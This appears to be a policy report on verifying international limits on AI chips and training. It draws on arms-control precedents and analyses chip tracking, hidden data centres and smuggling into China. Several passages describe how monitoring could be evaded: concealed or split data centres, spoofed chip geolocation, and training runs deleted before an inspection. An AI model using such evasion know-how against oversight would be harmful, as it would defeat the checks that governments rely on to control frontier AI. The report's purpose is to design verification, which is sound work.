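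Even START I undercounted some weapons. A Soviet heavy bomber could carry up to 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but each of the first 180 counted as carrying only eight. Those 180 bombers could therefore have carried 2,880 missiles but counted as carrying 1,440. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* puts the expected cuts in long-range warheads at 15% for the United States and 25% for the Soviet Union, with increases in warheads on some kinds of weapon.

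### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited other countries' chips but not those of the United States.

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie calls tiers in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 1 contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, where most companies could buy chips without a licence. Tier 3 contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and the strict controls on them stayed in place. Tier 2 contained all other countries, from India to Malta, and each received the same allocation whatever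 its size.

BIS measured the allocations in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 at 8-bit precision has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing each limit by 15,800 gives the approximate number of H100s.

| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP | H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
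|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| Country allocation after security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | Yes |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| Each nationally validated company, per country | 633 million at first, 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the country allocation as a cap of 50,000 advanced GPUs, which a government could double by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Measuring the allocation in total processing performance (TPP) has an advantage over counting chips, because a chip that is twice as fast uses up twice as much of the allocation, just as a missile with more warheads used up more of START I's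 warhead limit.

However, the rule's exemptions allowed more computing power than its caps did. A company that met strict security requirements could become a validated buyer with its own allocation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that such a buyer's chips no longer counted towards the country's cap. In 2027, one such company could have held more than six times the standard national allocation of computing power in a country, and several could have operated there at once. Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for a broader status that let them place up to 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the tier. Small orders were also exempt, so 30 buyers each making the largest exempt purchase could have imported more in one year than the country's allocation for all three years.

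BIS intended these exemptions to reward buyers for protecting their chips, and it set the validated companies' allocations about a year behind what it expected frontier training to require. The country figure was therefore a default for buyers without that status and did not cap a country's whole stock.

BIS planned to track the country allocations using the purchase orders in licence applications. This would have recorded sales, not where chips ended up. The rule cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

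American technology companies had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm their business, as The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reported. US partners and allies also protested. In May 2025, just before exporters were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

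Meanwhile, US policy turned towards selling more chips. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a national effort to have other countries adopt American AI. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began deciding case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

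The November 2026 rule has no country allocations. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries that BIS considers diversion risks: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under the arms embargo. Data centres that work together over a network count as one.

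Because the United States never enforced the country caps, nobody knows where competition would have moved under them. The controls on China give better evidence. They restricted chip shipments, but a Chinese company could still rent the same kind of chip in another country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented a new rule, which also controlled who could use the chips, as a way to stop such remote access from circumventing the existing restrictions.

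### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

A cap on numbers becomes weaker when each counted unit can do more. MIRVs weakened the freeze on missile silos by putting several warheads on one missile, and faster chips would weaken a plain chip count in the same way. Even under a cap on computing power, algorithmic progress could have a similar effect by getting more out of the same computing power.

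The cruisers show how producers respond to a technical definition. Chip makers have responded similarly. After the United States restricted chips by speed and connection bandwidth in 2022, NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. BIS changed its technical limits in 2023 to cover it. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar way to revise its definitions. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments only after eight years, which would be far too slow for AI chips.

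The comparison is weakest on economic cost. Battleships and nuclear missiles had no civilian customers, and a government that built fewer of them saved money. Moderates in Japan supported naval limits partly because an arms race would have burdened the economy. A government that capped its AI chips would restrict an industry that earns money and provides services to the public. The Iran nuclear deal is a closer comparison, because it capped centrifuges that can also enrich uranium for power stations.

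The Washington treaty set no limit on merchant fleets, even though a navy could put guns on civilian ships. It banned only preparations for converting them into warships, and it still allowed their decks to be strengthened for guns of up to 6 inches. This worked because an armed merchant ship was a poor substitute for a battleship. A data centre that serves customers can train a frontier model without any such conversion, so an agreement that exempted commercial chips would leave out most of the computing power it was meant to limit.

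## What do the chemical and biological weapons bans show about forbidding purposes?

Merchant ships made poor warships, so the naval treaties could leave them alone. Banning chemical and biological weapons was harder because many of the materials and equipment used to make them also have ordinary civilian uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies have also used to kill. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes in the same kind of tanks a weapons programme would need.

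The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid certain purposes. A company may own a poison to make plastics, but nobody may own it to make a weapon. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, makes both treaties a kind of use limit, although the chemical treaty also caps stocks.

### How the treaties define a weapon

Members of the biological treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The same article of the treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for the hostile use of such agents, in any quantity.

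The chemical treaty starts from the opposite end. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, according to the text published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty. The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
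- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Even then, the type and quantity of the chemical must fit the purpose. The definition of a toxic chemical covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of how or where it was made. The ban therefore also applies to poisons that haven't been invented yet.

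Both treaties use quantity as evidence of intent. An inspector can weigh a chemical and ask what it is for, but can't see what a government means to do with it. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but nobody would believe it needed five tonnes for that purpose. Quantity is much weaker evidence for chlorine, because a city uses so much of it to clean water that an army could take some without anyone noticing.

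### Schedules, thresholds and inspections

Inspectors could not choose which factories to visit using the general purpose criterion alone, because a great many handle toxic chemicals. The chemical treaty therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must report and which plants inspectors routinely visit. The ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. The treaty's full text, in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

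The drafters sorted chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and by how much industry makes for peaceful purposes. The table combines thresholds from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the Indian authority's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department.

| Group | Peaceful use | Examples | States declare a site above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
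|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g, or any amount for protective work | 100 g |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Often large | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
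| Other organic chemicals | Often large | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons, are also needed to make plastics. Triethanolamine, which can be turned into a mustard gas, is an ingredient of shampoo and bubble bath. A factory can make two million times as much phosgene as sarin before routine inspections begin. These thresholds follow the same reasoning as the ban, since a factory would need to explain why it made even 100 grams of sarin but might not need to explain 100 tonnes of phosgene.

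According to UK government guidance (2016), inspectors on a routine inspection check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its work is consistent with the treaty. Because they compare what they find with the owner's declaration, they do not have to work out from scratch what the plant is for. Workload verification would similarly compare a data centre's computing with its operator's declaration.

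Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at sites that country never declared. The OPCW must pass the request on to that country at least 12 hours before its team arrives at the border. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The inspected country must give the team access to establish the facts, but it may cover or seal off secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

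These are strong formal powers, but no country used them in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demanded a search and found nothing would have embarrassed itself and perhaps revealed its intelligence sources. If an AI agreement copied this procedure, countries might be just as reluctant to use it.

### A stock cap inside a purpose ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits both the uses and the quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. It also may not acquire more than one tonne in any year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or withdrawing them from old weapons stocks. In the terms used for AI chips, the limit on holdings is a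 stock cap, and the annual limit is close to a production cap.

The annex also limits the equipment. A country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small facility:

- no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres;
- all the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres together;
- the production lines may not be set up to run continuously.

Five 100-litre vessels would use up the whole allowance, so even a country that decided to cheat at its declared facility would produce nerve agent slowly. The MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters works similarly. Unlike those clusters, though, the chemical facility has inspectors, who monitor it through visits and on-site instruments. The treaty also allows smaller production elsewhere. One additional site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and medical or research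 sites may each make up to the same amount. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats some manufacturing capacity almost as strictly as the weapons. Equipment designed, built or used after 1945 to make Schedule 1 chemicals can count as a chemical weapons production facility, which the owner must declare and then destroy or, with permission, convert. Plants with a capacity of less than one tonne a year are exempt, as is the small facility that the treaty permits. Capacity means what a plant could make at full output, so running it slowly does not exempt it. A limit on FLOP/s would likewise count what a data centre could compute, even if half its chips were idle.

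A single ceiling of one tonne is workable for countries as different as Luxembourg and China because peaceful demand for nerve agents is tiny. It also simplifies inspection, since inspectors check whether the declared quantities are right and whether the total stays below the ceiling. Weight is a crude measure, because a tonne of one agent can be far deadlier than a tonne of another, but this hardly matters when almost no country has a good reason to hold close to a tonne.

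AI chips look much more like Schedule 3 chemicals. Their civilian market is huge, and a country's legitimate needs depend on its population and industry. The treaty sets no ceiling on how much phosgene a country may hold for peaceful purposes. Drafters following this precedent would require owners of large data centres to declare them and open them to inspection, but would not limit the total number of chips. Most of the AI proposals do roughly this.

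The precedent fits chips less well, though. A government can tolerate a neighbour's phosgene partly because phosgene is a poor substitute for a nerve agent. The chips in commercial data centres would also work well for banned purposes, so the case for a ceiling on stocks is stronger for chips than it was for phosgene.

### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty has the same kind of purpose ban but almost none of this machinery. It took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members, according to UNODA. It has only 15 articles and no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there, including action against itself.

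The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty even though it was one of the three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official copies. In the early 1970s, as the ban was coming into being, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Thousands of scientists and technicians there developed anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to send inspectors.

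Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. No peaceful purpose could justify that quantity, so the treaty's definition was enough to condemn the plant, but the treaty gave nobody the power to inspect it.

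In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. It would have made countries declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and governments have not agreed on a replacement.

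The two American objections, that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true of biology. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same tanks, so an inspector might learn a company's secrets and still be unable to rule out a weapon. Quantity is also poor evidence, since anyone with a vial of live bacteria can quickly grow a large amount. The United States had ratified the chemical treaty, with all its inspections, only four years earlier, so it was not objecting to inspections in general.

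Drafters of an AI agreement should expect both complaints again. Developers guard their code and models at least as closely as drug companies guard their cultures. A finished model is also more like a culture than a chemical, because it takes up little space and anyone who has it can copy it. Chips are more like the tanks, which don't multiply by themselves, so inspectors have a better chance of tracking chips than models.

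The biological weapons ban still has no inspectors, 25 years after the protocol failed, but talks on strengthening it continue. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, and the group is meeting in Geneva in December 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures have to cover threats from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that also works on biological risks, says in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the treaty faces a "defining test".

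### What the chemical ban achieved

The chemical treaty has a much better record, at least for the weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, after it and Russia both missed the final deadline of 2012. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, which they could do reliably because the owners had declared the weapons and wanted them gone.

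Syria is the hardest case. It joined the treaty in 2013, soon after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). His forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and a chlorine attack struck Douma in 2018 (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

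The two attacks exposed different weaknesses. Sarin is a Schedule 1 chemical, so a complete declaration and the one-tonne ceiling should have caught any remaining supply. Chlorine isn't on the schedules, but the general purpose criterion still made it a weapon as soon as someone used it to kill. A treaty that relied on lists would not have covered it. Even so, inspectors could hardly have prevented the attack by counting chlorine, because Syria needed it to treat its water.

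Inspectors had known for years that Syria's account of its chemical weapons programme was inconsistent. From 2014 onwards they raised 26 issues with its declaration, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Assad still did not open those sites.

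The inspectors made their breakthrough only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them into undeclared sites. They found dozens of chemical munitions there in May 2026. Some were rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to a Security Council briefing by the UN's disarmament chief, covered in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then corrected its declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and hidden munitions. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August, according to *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026), an Arabic article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Flatoff writes that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubts that the country's declaration will ever be completely accurate. Syria's army is still investigating how 75 undeclared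 cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

Hidden chips would undermine both kinds of limit in an AI agreement, because they would escape both the count and the monitoring. More encouragingly, the inspectors were right to be suspicious. Other countries could tell from gaps in the paperwork that something was missing, though not where it was.

### Novichok and the schedules

In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it linked to this attack and to the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

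Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok family in secret, and the schedules did not include it in 2018. The attack was illegal anyway, because the agent was a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. The missing entry mattered for verification, because countries had no specific duty to declare Novichok production under Schedule 1, and such agents did not count towards the one-tonne ceiling.

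In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichok-type agents and one for a group of carbamates. These were the first additions to the schedules, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. Most of the new entries describe a whole family of chemicals by its structure, so a chemist can't avoid them by slightly altering a molecule. The US later had to make a similar change to its chip rules because of NVIDIA's H800.

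Changing a schedule is much easier than amending the treaty. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member country objects within 90 days, the change passes without a vote and normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval. If a country objects, the full conference of members decides. An amendment to the main text fails if any country votes against it at the amendment conference.

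This division of labour would suit an AI agreement well. The treaty text could ban the development of superintelligence in general terms, and an annex could list the FLOP thresholds above which developers have to report a training run or ask for permission. If algorithmic progress made a smaller run dangerous, the general ban would still make it illegal while the parties revised the threshold. They would need to act faster than the chemical treaty's members, who took more than two years after the Salisbury attack to add the new entries. The MIRI agreement's emergency power to lower thresholds would help.

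### Why purpose is harder to judge for AI

The chemical weapons ban can rely on intent because people rarely make a nerve agent by accident. A plant that produces a restricted chemical as an unavoidable by-product doesn't count as a weapons facility if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of its output and inspectors have access. In AI, the main danger may be abilities that developers didn't intend. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, a company with a peaceful purpose, such as building a better coding assistant, could end up with a model that an AI treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty would therefore need rules based on what a training run is likely to produce as well as what the developer intends.

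Quantity is a better guide to purpose for individual training runs than for national chip stocks. If a developer said it needed 10^26 FLOP to train a model that reads X-rays, inspectors could reasonably ask why, because such a model should need far less computation than the world's largest systems. A country's total number of chips is much harder to question. Demand for AI services is growing quickly and has no obvious upper limit, so a government could explain almost any stock as preparation for future growth.

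The largest difference is in the evidence that remains afterwards. In August 2025, OPCW inspectors in Syria sampled decaying, buried barrels, and their laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. The inspectors could still learn what had been in the barrels despite arriving years late.

A chip keeps no such trace of its work once the operator clears its data, so one that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. The model itself would be evidence, but its owner can move the file elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to gather evidence while the chips are running, from sources such as logs or power measurements, or have it recorded by equipment the operator can't alter.

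The same difference affects how useful a challenge inspection would be. With 12 hours' notice, an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files, but would struggle to remove 20,000 chips along with their cooling and power supply. Inspectors could therefore find an undeclared data centre even if they couldn't tell what its chips had computed the day before.

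## How well can a count of chips be verified?

Counting chips is easier than verifying how they are used, at least for new chips, because very few companies can make them. The millions of chips that companies sold before anyone agreed to count them are harder to account for.

### Following new chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. A packaging plant joins them into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that few firms do each of these jobs. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to make almost all advanced logic dies, and it also dominates the packaging used for frontier AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

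Inspectors could therefore begin at a handful of factories and follow each chip through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. They could also compare the number of parts with the number of finished chips. If a packaging plant received 100,000 logic dies and shipped 80,000 chips, its owner would have to show inspectors the other 20,000 dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes a similar comparison without access to the factories. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the number of parts implied by its sales estimates with analysts' estimates of how many suppliers made.

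Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to work today if countries also refuse to export chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since they would have few factories to close. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. Simpler secret factories might become worthwhile if smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that could then be used to break the agreement.

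Inspectors would have to get inside Chinese factories to count the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Leaving out Huawei's chips would hardly change the world total, but it would make China's total misleadingly low.

Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the think tank CSET explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it could be diverted at each sale. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check where exported chips are: physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips in, inventory software and geolocation. They judged only physical inspections and one type of geolocation good enough.

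One type of geolocation measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, this method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location. If a government could do this, inspectors would still have to visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed.

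### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement has to control any group of chips large enough to break it. They divide this into three sub-problems:

- **preventing escape from the control regime**, so that monitored chips do no forbidden work;
- **preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition**, so that every new chip enters a monitored site;
- **detecting hidden capacity**, so that existing chips nobody declared also come under control.

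As a violation takes less computing power, for example through algorithmic progress, monitoring known chips becomes more expensive because more owners need watching. Inspectors can still check each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips also continues to work. Finding hidden chips eventually becomes infeasible because small data centres look like ordinary buildings, and inspectors can't cut the power to a site they haven't found.

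If tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement. Even so, the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed pay less attention to this search than to controlling known chips. Two of them, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no measures for finding hidden facilities.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten use them to estimate how many chips might be missing:

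| Frontier AI chips | Millions |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 |

They expect further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the last two groups, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A real one would probably be much smaller, since to reach that size its owner would have to collect nearly all the missing chips in one place.

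Koopmanschap and Barten call these figures chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI corrected its database in April 2026, it said a million H100-equivalents was about 5% of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group. This error inflated the total by about a million, which is about as much as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

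Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The database leaves out some smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Inspectors with access to factory records should be able to count chips much more accurately.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the world's chips, although it looked only for large data centres. Its ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, as *AI Chip Owners* explains. A treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located, its owner's country or the country of the customer using it.

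Recent cases show how much this choice matters. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stored in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so that stockpile alone would substantially change China's total.

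Location is probably the most practical basis for a count, because inspectors can check it themselves. Counted by location, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The stock is also growing quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of Koopmanschap and Barten's world total. Until governments start tracking production, each year adds more chips that inspectors would later have to find.

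### Finding a hidden data centre

Inspectors can search for undeclared chips through people and documents, such as whistleblowers, building permits and sales records. They can also look for the buildings. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its power supply and cooling equipment are the main clues. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these clues weaken as a site gets smaller:

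| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Can inspectors find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | With difficulty |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Not from its outside appearance |

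The largest site in the table needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its power use resembles that of many businesses that have refrigeration or operate around the clock.

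Electricity records are of limited help, even for large sites, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors can still use the records to decide which buildings to visit, and Scher and colleagues note that governments can share them more readily than most intelligence.

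The 10,000-chip limit is based on a study in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all the smaller ones. There were only four of those, and the largest was 3.2 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about sites just below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that more effort or the secret methods of intelligence agencies might reveal smaller sites.

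All these estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding the data centre. A government could try to hide one by generating its own electricity, putting the chips underground and keeping foreign aircraft away. The training run wouldn't be obvious from internet traffic either, because most of the data moves between chips inside the building. Sensors can detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion. Baker and colleagues add that underwater data centres would be hard to find through inspections.

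Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. They assume that enforcement works as planned, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what legal and commercial obstacles inspectors would meet. The study doesn't cover consumer graphics cards.

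The search will get harder as chips become more energy-efficient. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100-type chips of the cloud company CoreWeave needed about 1.5 kilowatts each in 2024. The newer chips at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, need about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. They therefore use about a fifth less electricity, and give off about a fifth less heat, for the same computing power.

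Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings, partly because better distributed training methods could let many data centres work as one. A state could then divide 10,000 chips among ten sites, each too small for satellites to recognise reliably. Sales records would still show that 10,000 chips were missing. Scher and colleagues hope that tracking chips would expose even classified government projects, which have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

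Baker and colleagues suggest that records from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could narrow the search further. They also suggest comparing declared data centres with their building designs to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites.

### What smuggling reveals about the error

US export controls are a real-world test of how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

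Epoch made this estimate in two ways. One method added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The central estimates were similar, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses. Epoch assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

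Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported total. In one, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of servers. According to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), the group is accused of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. A treaty inspector would therefore have to check that chips are genuine, not only that the racks look full.

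The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established where the rest went, and they may not all have gone to China. Still, comparing sales with an inventory revealed the gap, and treaty inspectors would make the same comparison.

Prosecutors have brought more smuggling cases since Epoch's estimate. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 advanced servers, as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More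 Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026) also traced shipments through Southeast Asia, and found that some restricted chips reached China through university purchases.

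Estimates of China's chip stock give a rough idea of how wrong a national count could be. Epoch's estimates imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, so outsiders know China's stock only to within a factor of about two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because little information is public.

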